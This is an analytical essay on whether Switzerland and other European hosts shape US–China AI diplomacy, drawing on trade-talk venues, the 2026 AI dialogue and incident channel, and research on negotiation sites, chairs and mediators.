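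China's response was friendlier, but it is hard to tell what hosting contributed. On 30 May Cassis went to Hong Kong at the invitation of Foreign Minister Wang Yi for the launch of a new mediation organisation. FDFA's *Ignazio Cassis presents Swiss policy of good offices in Hong Kong* (2025) attributes the invitation to Switzerland's reputation in this field. Cassis told the audience that the choice of Geneva for the trade talks showed confidence in Switzerland. He and Wang also discussed updating the two countries' free trade agreement. They had already met in Beijing on 24 April, before the trade talks. China gained too, because a Swiss minister's presence lent respectability to a body that may one day compete with Geneva. Switzerland did not sign the organisation's founding convention.

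The foreign press noticed Switzerland, which matters under the government's own criteria. *Switzerland in the foreign media* (2025), a review by Presence Switzerland, the foreign ministry's image-monitoring unit, found that some outlets reported the negotiators' praise for the setting, but that the country attracted attention mainly as a host and less as an active intermediary.

This example counts against the idea that a grateful guest will return the favour, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. Tariffs affect American revenue, industry and voters, so Trump had good reason to separate them from Swiss hospitality in Geneva. Accepting a Swiss suggestion about the agenda for AI talks would be a much smaller concession. It is also impossible to know what the tariff would have been if the talks had taken place elsewhere. But the episode does show that access to senior Americans, which Swiss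 officials count as a main benefit of hosting, did not protect Switzerland when Swiss and American interests conflicted.

### Doubts about Swiss neutrality

Standing can also decline. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia, and some people at home and abroad asked whether it was still neutral. Sanctions were not new to Switzerland. It joined the League of Nations in 1920 on the understanding that it would join economic sanctions but not military ones, returned to full neutrality in 1938, and has applied UN sanctions since 1990. The 2022 sanctions were more contentious because they targeted a great power and because the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, had not approved them.

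The Swiss disagree about whether neutrality should limit sanctions. The Swiss government's page for voters, *Neutrality Initiative*, argues that neutrality helps the country provide good offices and that Switzerland can take part in sanctions and stay neutral. According to Swissinfo, supporters of the initiative, including members of the Swiss People's Party, want the constitution to ban sanctions unless the Security Council has decided on them. That would have prevented Swiss sanctions on Russia. The upper house of parliament rejected the initiative and proposed a milder article on neutrality. The government put the initiative to a national vote on 27 September 2026.

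China stayed away from the Swiss-led summit on peace in Ukraine in June 2024, which Russia did not attend, and promoted its own plan to end the war. But Chinese officials came to Geneva for the AI talks a month before the summit and for the trade talks in 2025, so Beijing seems to have objected to the summit more than to Switzerland as a venue. Lanxin Xiang, an emeritus professor at the Geneva Graduate Institute who studies relations between China, the US and Europe, thinks no other country can yet replace Switzerland, provided it remains neutral. Xiang also thinks Switzerland can do little more than offer the two powers a platform.

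American officials have less reason to mind, since Washington wanted other countries to punish Russia. In a South China Morning Post article about the 2021 US–China talks in Zurich, before the war, Shi called neutral Switzerland an obvious choice for Washington and wrote that neither power had anything against it. The Americans have since returned to Switzerland for talks with both China and Iran.

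So far, the sanctions have damaged Switzerland's standing with Russia more than with the United States or China. A dispute closer to AI could do more harm. If Washington pressed Switzerland to join its controls on technology going to China, either answer would upset one of the two countries. The Federal Council's foreign policy report warns that other countries watch Swiss positions closely in a polarised world, and that those positions can have immediate consequences.

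### A host with its own ideas

Many Swiss officials want to do more than host talks, and the government hopes to play "an active role in shaping the international debate" on AI. But a host that promotes its own ideas may lose the trust that brings it meetings. *Switzerland's good offices* (FDFA, 2025) says mediators must have "no hidden agendas". Stein similarly thinks neutrality builds trust because Switzerland has no vested interest in the outcome.

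It is easier to believe that Switzerland has no stake in a civil war in Mozambique than that it has none in AI. Swiss companies and universities use American and Chinese technology, and some Swiss experts worry about depending on it. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* announces a conference in November 2026 on how the country should respond to American and Chinese dominance, and cites American export controls on advanced models as one of the reasons. The conference is an official "Road to Geneva" event. Its agenda is public, but it makes plain to both Washington and Beijing that Switzerland has a stake.

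Two recent failures suggest that a host can drive countries away by trying to shape the substance. At the Ukraine summit, Switzerland chose the subject and ran the process, and China declined to come. In March 2025, Switzerland cancelled a conference on applying the Geneva Conventions in the occupied Palestinian territories because too few countries would attend. According to Swissinfo, many countries disliked the planned joint declaration. In both cases Switzerland had more control over the substance than at the trade talks, but more trouble getting countries to attend. But wars in Ukraine and the Middle East are unusually divisive, so a modest proposal on AI incidents might not deter anyone.

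The plans for 2027 may already reflect this caution. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (November 2025) named human and fundamental rights as one focus. By August 2026 the two official priorities were prosperity and trustworthy use, and neither heading mentioned rights. The organisers may have included rights under "trustworthy use". They may also have recognised that a summit on human rights would attract less support from Beijing, and perhaps from Washington.

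Switzerland can sometimes both host and mediate. In 2002 it hosted and co-mediated talks at the Bürgenstock that produced a ceasefire in the Nuba Mountains of Sudan. The FDFA's rule is to offer or accept such a role only if all the parties agree. Two great powers can refuse without consequence, and Stein adds that Switzerland neither can nor wants to apply pressure.

Switzerland can still pay others to develop ideas. The urgent measures for 2026 include more money for UN research institutes in Geneva, such as UNIDIR. A proposal from a UN institute would probably meet less suspicion than one from the host government. American and Chinese officials could also read it at home and take it up without owing Switzerland anything.

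## Whether the two governments still need a European venue: the talks of 2025 and 2026

Switzerland's standing as a host is worth less if the United States and China no longer want to meet in Europe. In 2025 they held tariff talks in a series of European cities. By late 2026 they were discussing AI in New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and their leaders planned to meet again in Miami. This shift is unsurprising if a host only supplies rooms, which governments can easily find elsewhere, but anyone who thinks neutral ground makes meetings possible has to explain why the two rivals stopped needing it.

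### Eight rounds of trade talks

Where the trade talks are held matters because the official AI dialogue is now part of the same series, which China calls the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China and Bessent for the United States. 人民网's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry briefing, describes the September 2026 talks as the eighth round.

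| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–11 May 2025 | Geneva |
| 2 | 9–10 June 2025 | London |
| 3 | 28–29 July 2025 | Stockholm |
| 4 | 14–15 September 2025 | Madrid |
| 5 | 25–26 October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur |
| 6 | March 2026 | Paris |
| 7 | May 2026 | South Korea |
| 8 | 20–23 September 2026 | New York and Washington |

The entries for March and May 2026 are less certain than the others, though with them the list does come to eight.

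Legal neutrality evidently had little to do with the choice of venue. Britain, Sweden, Spain and France all belong to NATO, and the negotiators went to Switzerland only once. No city hosted two rounds. Any loyalty the Swiss earned by hosting the first round did not bring them the second.

From October 2025 the talks mostly followed the leaders' travel plans. The Kuala Lumpur round coincided with a summit of Southeast Asian leaders that Trump attended. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The South Korean round came just before the Beijing summit, and the eighth round ended as Xi began a state visit to Washington.

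Relations also improved over these months, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. The two countries had tariffs of over 100% on each other's goods when their negotiators went to Geneva, but had reached a truce by the time they met in New York. They may no longer have needed neutral ground because they were getting on better, or they may have met wherever their leaders were going next, and the leaders were visiting each other because relations had improved.

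### How AI joined the trade talks

AI was a minor topic at first. In Busan, Xi listed it among several possible areas of cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

In May it was still unclear whether trade officials would run the dialogue. The leaders had also created a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the Board's apparent focus on "non-sensitive goods" would keep AI and advanced chips off its agenda. The two governments instead put AI into the wider series of talks led by He and Bessent.

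On Sunday 20 September, as the eighth round opened, economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry announced that He and Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism, but He, a vice-premier, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, far outrank the people who led those talks.

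Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Near the end of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published an agreement, under which they had established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

The published accounts nearly match, which is an improvement on the two readouts from Geneva, but the small differences may still matter. According to Stan, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November. The White House also wrote "super intelligence" where Xinhua wrote "AI".

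Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue must not "be allowed to drift toward global governance". Geneva's UN agencies attract China, which wants the UN to lead, but an American official with Kratsios's views might see them as a reason to meet somewhere else.

### What is in writing and what works

Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen talks when he spoke in New York about a week before the leaders met on 19 November. He said the Americans would hold consultations on AI during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and hoped to set up a way to report risks and to compare methods of testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* adds that he expected the testing discussions to cover advanced models before their release.

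The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered Taiwan, farm trade and Iran. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The best-known AI result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

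| Point | American source | Chinese source | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry statement | November round not publicly confirmed |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry statement | Not working in mid-November; no launch reported since |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Xi's broader remark about human control of AI | Not in any joint text |

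The military understanding is the weakest of these results. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, which could cover anything from choosing a target to ordering fuel. He then said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which most armed forces could accept without changing anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

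The incident channel exists in writing but was not yet working in mid-November. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters, in remarks carried by VOA (2026), that most contact was still between senior officials speaking directly. That may be enough while He and Bessent talk often, but it would be a poor substitute for a working channel if an incident happened at night or after one of them had left office.

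The fact sheet does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer the line on each side. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, raised the case that seems most urgent. If one country's AI agents accidentally got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government could convince the second that this was not an attack.

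It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it had happened.

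A second dialogue would probably have left some trace, since the Chinese ministry announced the September one within days, though the lack of any report is weak evidence that none took place. The Americans might also have counted the consultations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, as the wording "by November" allows that reading. But the reported date of 27 November suggests that the Chinese, at least, expected a separate meeting.

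### Why leaders' visits replaced third-country meetings

The 2026 calendar made it unusually easy for the two leaders to meet without going to a third country. China was hosting APEC and the United States was hosting the G20, the group of the largest economies. In May the two governments promised to support each other as hosts and announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). With Trump's visit to Beijing, that made four planned meetings in eight months, all in China or the United States.

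Each of these meetings gave officials a deadline. He Lifeng's and Bessent's teams met just before Xi's state visit, and the leaders announced the AI agreement at the end of the visit. The one day of talks in 2024 had taken six months of diplomacy to arrange after the two presidents agreed on a sentence about them. Trade negotiators who already meet regularly can add AI to their agenda without having to find a host city.

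The two governments can also meet by video, which requires no host city. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video a week later.

Taking turns as host also removes one of the main arguments for neutral ground. A government may look weak if it visits its rival's capital and the rival never visits in return, but the trip does little harm to its image if the rival has just visited or has promised to. The two armed forces also took turns hosting in 2026. Their working groups met in Hawaii in May, in Washington in early November and in Shanghai two weeks later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

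The arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and a series of summits provides only part of that habit. The 2024 AI dialogue also began with an agreement between two presidents, and it lapsed when one of them left office.

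Putting AI into the trade talks creates a different weakness, because a quarrel about trade can now stop the discussion of AI incidents. The two governments quarrelled often that autumn. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained about that rule, American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and a new American warning on doing business in China, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reports. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

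### Thailand, Singapore and other rivals for unofficial talks

Unofficial groups can choose a venue more freely than governments can, and many have chosen Asia or the Gulf. The military experts who met in Thailand in May 2024 had made more progress than the officials who met in Geneva that month. Their series of meetings took up AI in about 2018, and by the time of the Thai meeting the Americans hoped to finish a set of proposed standards for testing military AI, according to DefenseScoop.

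The group had used role-play to get beyond general principles. In one exercise, a fault in a weapon's algorithm causes it to hit an aircraft and kill a pilot from another country. The players used invented countries such as "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". They soon saw that nobody in a tense period would believe the strike was an accident, which a former American official called "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

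The experts then worked on how to investigate such an accident. Neither government would let the other's investigators in, so the standards had to give each side some reason to trust the other's findings, and to trust that the faulty weapon would stay out of use until it was fixed. They also considered what should count as an incident, such as a death or the loss of equipment ranging from a tank to a ship. There is still no public definition of an incident for the governments' own incident channel. Meeting in Thailand made no difference to this work, and meeting in Geneva would not have either.

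Singapore is a more serious competitor because its government organises meetings as well as hosting them. In April 2025 it brought together about a hundred researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and keeping control of them after release. Neither the British nor the Italian government had a comparable role in the scientists' dialogues held in its country. But the Singapore meeting was much broader than a US–China dialogue, and research topics are easier to agree on than red lines.

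Singapore's position between the two powers may be getting harder to hold. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against technology theft and smuggling. South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain also signed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Several of the obvious alternatives to Geneva have therefore sided with the United States on one part of the AI rivalry, while Switzerland did not sign. It is too early to know whether this will matter to Chinese experts, who have kept going to Munich even though Germany is in NATO.

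The IDAIS scientists returned to Europe in April 2026 for their London meeting, while the official talks were moving away from Europe. None of their five meetings has taken place in the United States. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have held all their in-person rounds in third countries.

So taking turns as host seems to work less well for scientists than for presidents and admirals. Chinese researchers invited to California may have the same worries about visas and loyalty as Americans invited to Beijing, and no summit invitation protects them. London might have been chosen simply because the organisers had a partner at Oxford. But if organisers find the United States difficult, they need another Western venue, and Europe is the obvious choice.

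### Whether neutral ground will matter again

There is a strong case that the two governments no longer need Europe as a venue. In 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel without a European host, a mediator or, apparently, any third country's help. Their one official AI meeting in Europe produced two readouts but did not lead to a second round. They also managed without Europe in the tariff war of 2018 and 2019, when negotiators travelled between Washington and Beijing, with one round in Shanghai, and reached a partial deal despite bad relations.

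The opposing argument is that US–China relations were good in 2026, and that people notice the value of neutral ground only when relations are bad. The two navies' safety talks stopped in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. During that gap, Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna and Malta. In 2025, when tariffs were at their highest, the negotiators first met in Geneva and continued to meet in third countries until the leaders began visiting each other.

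That sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a neutral venue would have saved the talks that stopped. China suspended the naval meetings to show anger, and it could just as easily have refused to attend them in Geneva. A neutral venue seems most useful a little later, when both governments want to talk again but neither wants to be seen travelling to the other. That period is probably brief, and Kuala Lumpur or Doha could host the talks too.

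A failed truce in January would test whether the two governments still need a European venue. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would lose the officials who run it. Diplomats might run it again, as they did in 2024, or unofficial groups might continue the discussion for a while, mostly in third countries as before. In an emergency, the incident channel would matter more than either, and it needs staff and a working line more than a venue.

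Europe may get some of the meetings back even if the truce holds. In 2027 Vietnam is due to host APEC and Britain the G20, so if Trump and Xi keep meeting at summits, they will have to do so in third countries.

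## Whether the place of a negotiation changes its result: research on sites, chairs and mediators

If Trump and Xi meet in Vietnam or Britain in 2027, neither will be on home ground. That might change the balance between them, since many negotiators think they do better at home, but it would not necessarily give the host any say in what the two leaders agree. People who praise neutral venues often treat these two effects as one, although researchers mostly study them separately. Psychologists have tested whether the home side gets a better deal, and political scientists have asked what a third party gains by chairing or mediating.

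### The home side's advantage

Negotiators can meet at home, at the other side's place or somewhere else, or they can negotiate electronically without meeting (Tufts Magazine, *My Place or Yours?*). *Location in negotiation* (Brown and Baer, 2011) used three experiments to test the advantage of being at home.

In the first experiment, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Playing hardball in negotiations*, a student took over a private office and had 20 minutes to make it feel like home. The student chose a chair and some posters, put a name outside the door, wrote a schedule on the board and received a key. A second student then bargained with this "resident" over the price of a pound of coffee. Some of the second students believed the office belonged to the resident, which made them visitors. Others believed the resident had no lasting claim to the room and had only arrived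 a little earlier, so the room was neutral for them.

Residents did better than students in the neutral condition, who did better than visitors. A neutral site therefore seems to remove both the home side's advantage and the visitor's handicap. Baer estimates that the home side can expect to claim between 60% and 160% more value than the visitor. If the two were dividing 100 francs, the home side would get about 62 to 72 of them, a large effect given how briefly the residents had occupied the site.

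Differences in confidence explained part of the gap in the second experiment, in which students filled in a questionnaire on their confidence before bargaining. In the third, Brown and Baer gave visitors a fake assessment and told them they were skilled negotiators, which helped to close the gap.

The neutral condition makes these experiments more useful than earlier ones. In *Effects of Environmental Context in Negotiating Situations*, Martindale paired 60 male students, and each pair met in one partner's dormitory room. They played opposing lawyers who had to agree on a prison sentence, and Martindale looked at who spoke more and who won. Without a neutral room for comparison, this design can't separate the host's advantage from the guest's handicap, or show what moving the talks elsewhere would do.

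Who owns the venue may matter more than how pleasant it is. People who negotiated on a beach in virtual reality felt happier and less stressed than people in a virtual office, but their results were no different. Geneva's lakeside setting probably doesn't help much either.

Diplomacy differs greatly from students haggling over coffee. Haggling is what researchers call distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A dispute over chip exports is partly like that, but a line for reporting AI incidents could benefit both countries. Diplomats also arrive with instructions and years of practice, so an unfamiliar room probably lowers their confidence less than it would a student's. If two governments take turns as host, as the United States and China did in 2026, any home advantage should roughly even out.

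The incident channel is a recent case that fits the pattern, since it began as an American proposal at talks in the United States. But China may have wanted the channel anyway.

These experiments also had no third party acting as host. The neutral site removed the resident's advantage, which supports the idea that such a site changes the balance between two parties, but the experiments provide no evidence that the site's owner gains influence.

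### Why the record of real disputes does not settle it

Bercovitch, a political scientist, used historical data to analyse what makes international mediation effective. The intensity of the dispute, the mediator's strategy and the issues had the most influence. Timing, the difference in power between the parties and their earlier relations had a weaker effect. The location of the talks is not among these factors, perhaps because it mattered less or because the analysis did not isolate its effect.

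Success rates for different kinds of site would be hard to interpret, because governments choose their venues and may take easier disputes to some sites than to others. Suppose that 50 disputes are easy and 50 are hard, that mediators settle 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and that the location makes no difference. If 40 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones go to one party's capital, mediators there will settle 26 out of 50, or 52%. Mediators at neutral sites will get the other 10 easy disputes and 40 hard ones and settle 14 out of 50, or 28%, so neutral sites will seem to make settlement less likely.

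The bias can also favour neutral sites, which will look more effective than they are if enemies agree to travel to a third country only when they are nearly ready for a deal. Researchers can allow for the intensity of a dispute, but it is much harder to measure how much each side wanted to settle, which affects both the choice of venue and the result. The same problem arises with the US–China trade talks, because relations improved as the venues changed.

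Success rates also don't show which side got the better deal, which is what Brown and Baer measured. A neutral site could make an agreement more likely without changing which side does better.

### How a chair gains power

A host who also chairs the talks has more ways to influence them. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments give power to a chair and how the chair can use it. Tallberg argues that in talks among many governments, the agenda may be too crowded or unstable to handle, so governments let a chair manage it. They also let the chair broker compromises, because parties may hide what they would accept and so miss a deal that would have suited everyone. Finally, the group may need someone to deal with outsiders, and the chair can represent it.

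Brokering gives the chair private information. A government has good reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it, because if the others know its limit, they will push it that far. But it may tell the chair its real limit in confidence, so that the chair can look for a deal that everyone could accept. After enough of these conversations, the chair knows better than any of the parties which deals are possible. Many chairs can also call on a permanent secretariat that knows the subject and the rules.

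The chair's other source of power is procedure. Chairs influence how often the parties meet, in what groups, and in what order they discuss the issues. They decide who speaks and sum up the results. Most usefully, a chair may write a single negotiating text to replace competing proposals.

Suppose five different texts would each leave every government better off than no agreement. The governments can't easily identify all five, because they don't know each other's limits. The chair can, and can draft the one the chair prefers. In Tallberg's terms, such a chair makes the negotiation more efficient, by finding a deal the parties might have missed, and also affects how the gains are distributed.

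The rules limit how much a chair can influence the result. If every party has to agree, fewer texts are acceptable, so the chair has less room to favour one of them than under majority voting. Governments can also limit the chair's influence by rotating the position, choosing someone from a country with weak or moderate preferences, or appointing co-chairs who monitor each other. The United States and China chaired the 2024 Geneva talks jointly, so no third party had a chair's private information or drafting power.

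Tallberg (2009) found strong support for the theory in the European Union, where governments have used the presidency to influence deals. But EU governments take turns holding the presidency, so each can put up with a self-interested chair while it waits for its own turn. The United States and China would have no turn to wait for if they let a Swiss diplomat chair their talks.

Other researchers give more weight to the chair's reputation. Blavoukos and Bourantonis list a chair's resources as including political capital, such as legitimacy and political support, as well as undisclosed information. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that negotiators let a chair work on the substance only if they trust the chair to be competent and to act in everyone's interest. They compared the climate conference that failed in Copenhagen in 2009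 with the one that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015. The host country supplied the chair both times, so hosting can't explain the difference. Greater trust in the chair might explain the success in Paris, although by 2015 the United States and China had also reached their own climate understanding.

This disagreement matters to a host with its own ideas about the outcome. If Tallberg is right, a chair can favour certain outcomes as far as the rules allow. But if influence rests mainly on trust, a chair who tries this may lose that trust as soon as the parties notice. Tallberg presents the second possibility as a rival theory.

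### What different mediators achieve

A mediator can work without chairing the talks. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, describe three roles a mediator can play. A communicator carries messages between parties that can't or won't talk directly. A formulator also suggests solutions and new ways to define the problem. A manipulator uses power and resources to push the parties towards a deal. Later researchers often call the communicator's style "facilitation".

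Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared the three styles in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and calm crises, while facilitation did most to keep tension lower afterwards. Formulation was not the most effective style on any measure. Beardsley and colleagues recommend a mix of styles.

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments. Experiments are a useful check because the researchers, not the parties, normally decide who gets a mediator. Mediation made agreement more likely, shortened the simulated crises and left the participants more satisfied. A manipulative style again worked better than a facilitative one.

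Peace Science Digest summarises research comparing mediators who rely on capability, such as a powerful state's ability to reward or punish, with mediators who rely on credibility. The powerful mediators were more likely to get a first agreement, but it tended not to last. Agreements that credible mediators arranged lasted longer, though they may have taken longer to reach.

This is encouraging for a small country with a good reputation and little military power, though the historical results may overstate the effect of facilitation. Mediators can rely on facilitation when the parties already want to get along, and those parties are also more likely to stay at peace.

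### Where leverage comes from

Mediators need leverage to get parties to listen, and Zartman and Touval find only three sources of it. These are the parties' need for a way out of their conflict, the mediator's ability to tilt towards one side, and the mediator's ability to offer or withhold something, such as aid. The need for a way out matters most, and a mediator can make the parties more aware of it but can't create it. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, similarly describes leverage as mostly persuasion, which works only if the parties' alternatives to an agreement are unattractive.

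Zartman and Touval also doubt that a mediator has to be impartial. During the Iran hostage crisis, the United States accepted Algeria as a mediator because the Algerians could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. In 1966 Pakistan accepted the Soviet Union, which was friendlier with India, partly because the Soviets could bring India into an agreement. In both cases the parties cared more about getting an acceptable result than about the mediator's neutrality. This fits poorly with how the Swiss present neutrality, as the basis of trust.

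However, Zartman and Touval relied on eight cases and mainly wanted to explain successful mediation. Successful cases can't show how often parties turn a biased mediator away. One of the eight suggests that some mediators can work without much power. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose members are all Swiss, has little leverage, but governments value its approval and seldom see their vital interests at stake in the humanitarian questions it handles. Washington and Beijing are likely to see vital interests at stake in advanced AI.

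Small and medium-sized states often mediate to gain standing, because they have few other ways to get it. Algeria apparently hoped that helping to free the American hostages in Iran would improve its relations with the United States, which was supporting Morocco against an Algerian-backed movement in Western Sahara. US tariffs on Swiss goods in 2025 show that hosts and mediators can't rely on such gratitude.

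### How researchers evaluate Track II dialogues

Private dialogues are harder to assess because they can affect governments only indirectly. Researchers call the movement of ideas from unofficial talks to official ones "transfer". Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) notes that people sometimes move from unofficial talks to official ones too. A dialogue may also have influence just by showing officials that a new approach is possible.

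The Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) divides the process by which track two talks influence policy into three parts. In socialisation, participants get used to each other's ways of thinking. In filtering, people make others' ideas their own. In transmission, the ideas become policy. This division makes the process easier to study because each part leaves different evidence. Interviews can reveal whether participants changed their minds, articles and speeches may show an idea spreading at home, and official documents may eventually contain it. A dialogue can change its participants' thinking without affecting their governments' policies.

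Another method is to compare several dialogues. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy*, studied four between Israelis and Palestinians, on water and on Jerusalem. She compared their contributions to negotiations and the strategies used to transfer their ideas. Allen, Badr and colleagues (2013), in *Bridging Divides*, sorted Middle Eastern dialogues by their potential use to official diplomacy. They classed those on Iran as able to support official talks, those on Egypt as able to prepare the ground, and those on Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon as having limited influence. They also drew up an evaluation survey. Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, used interviews to study transfer in the wars in Yemen and Syria, and provided a framework that organisers can use to plan for transfer as well as assess it.

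Cause and effect are hard to establish with any of these methods. Participants may exaggerate their influence, officials may prefer to take the credit, and confidentiality hides the records. An idea can also reach a government through several channels at once. To show convincingly that an idea came from the dialogue, a researcher would need dated records of it being discussed there before it appeared in official papers, and some sign that a particular official took it from there.

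The Pugwash scientists' influence on the Soviet decision to accept limits on anti-ballistic missiles has been well studied. Access to senior decision-makers, a moment when policy was open to change and trust among the scientists all seem to have mattered, and a venue can do very little to provide them.

### What to expect from the European hosts

The table applies this research to the European meetings. The last column is a prediction based on the role each host or organiser held, not a finding about what happened.

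| Meetings | Who did what | Closest role in the research | Expected influence on substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks, Geneva, 2024 | The two governments chaired, and Switzerland admitted them | None for Switzerland | None for Switzerland |
| Private talks, Geneva, 2023 | The Shaikh Group brought the participants together | Facilitator | Some for the group, none for Switzerland |
| Scientists' dialogues near Oxford, in Venice and in London | FAR.AI, then the Safe AI Forum, organised the talks and probably prepared drafts | Chair, with some of a formulator's work | Considerable for the organisers, none for Britain or Italy |
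| Brookings–Tsinghua rounds in Munich | The two teams ran their own dialogue | No third party | None for Germany |
| Trade talks, Geneva, 2025 | Swiss ministers urged both governments to come | Communicator, before the talks | Little, though perhaps some over whether and where the two sides met |
| Geneva AI Summit, 2027 | Switzerland is organising the summit | Chair | Some for Switzerland, less if every government must agree |

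These predictions are reliable only to the extent that AI talks resemble the cases researchers have studied. Tallberg's theory fits the 2027 summit best, because many governments will attend with many proposals. It also fits the scientists' dialogues fairly well, although their organisers have more freedom than a chair who needs unanimity.

The theory fits official talks between two governments less well, because two delegations produce fewer proposals than fifty and can usually manage without a chair. But Tallberg notes that negotiators hiding their true limits is a serious problem in two-party talks too. A trusted go-between could therefore still help, and might have helped before the 2024 Geneva talks.

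The size of the home advantage that Brown and Baer measured, in a haggle over a single price, is probably a poor guide to AI talks, even though He and Bessent now handle both trade and AI. Trade negotiators can give way on one product in return for another, and put a price on both. It is much harder to put a price on a promise to test AI models, or to check that the other side is keeping it.

Findings about wars are harder to apply to the AI rivalry. Mediators in wars often have leverage because neither side can win and the fighting hurts both. The AI rivalry has no such stalemate. Each government can believe it is better off competing, and neither needs Switzerland to reach the other. Switzerland's support also wouldn't strengthen either side, and it has nothing to offer them in exchange for concessions.

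A serious AI incident could change this quickly. If nobody answered the incident channel, both governments might want a third country to carry messages, as Switzerland has done for the United States and Iran. The Swiss could do this through their embassies in Washington and Beijing, without hosting a meeting.

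## Whether anything from these meetings reached government policy

If the European meetings influenced American and Chinese policy, some trace of them should appear in what the two governments later agreed. The most likely places to look are the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, the 2026 talks about keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, and any official text that takes up the scientists' red lines or emergency plans. Working backwards from these outcomes is safer than starting from the meetings, because experts have discussed so many AI risks since 2023 that almost any policy will resemble something they said.

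### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The evidence for this agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 2026 understanding on military AI, which is mainly Bessent's word.

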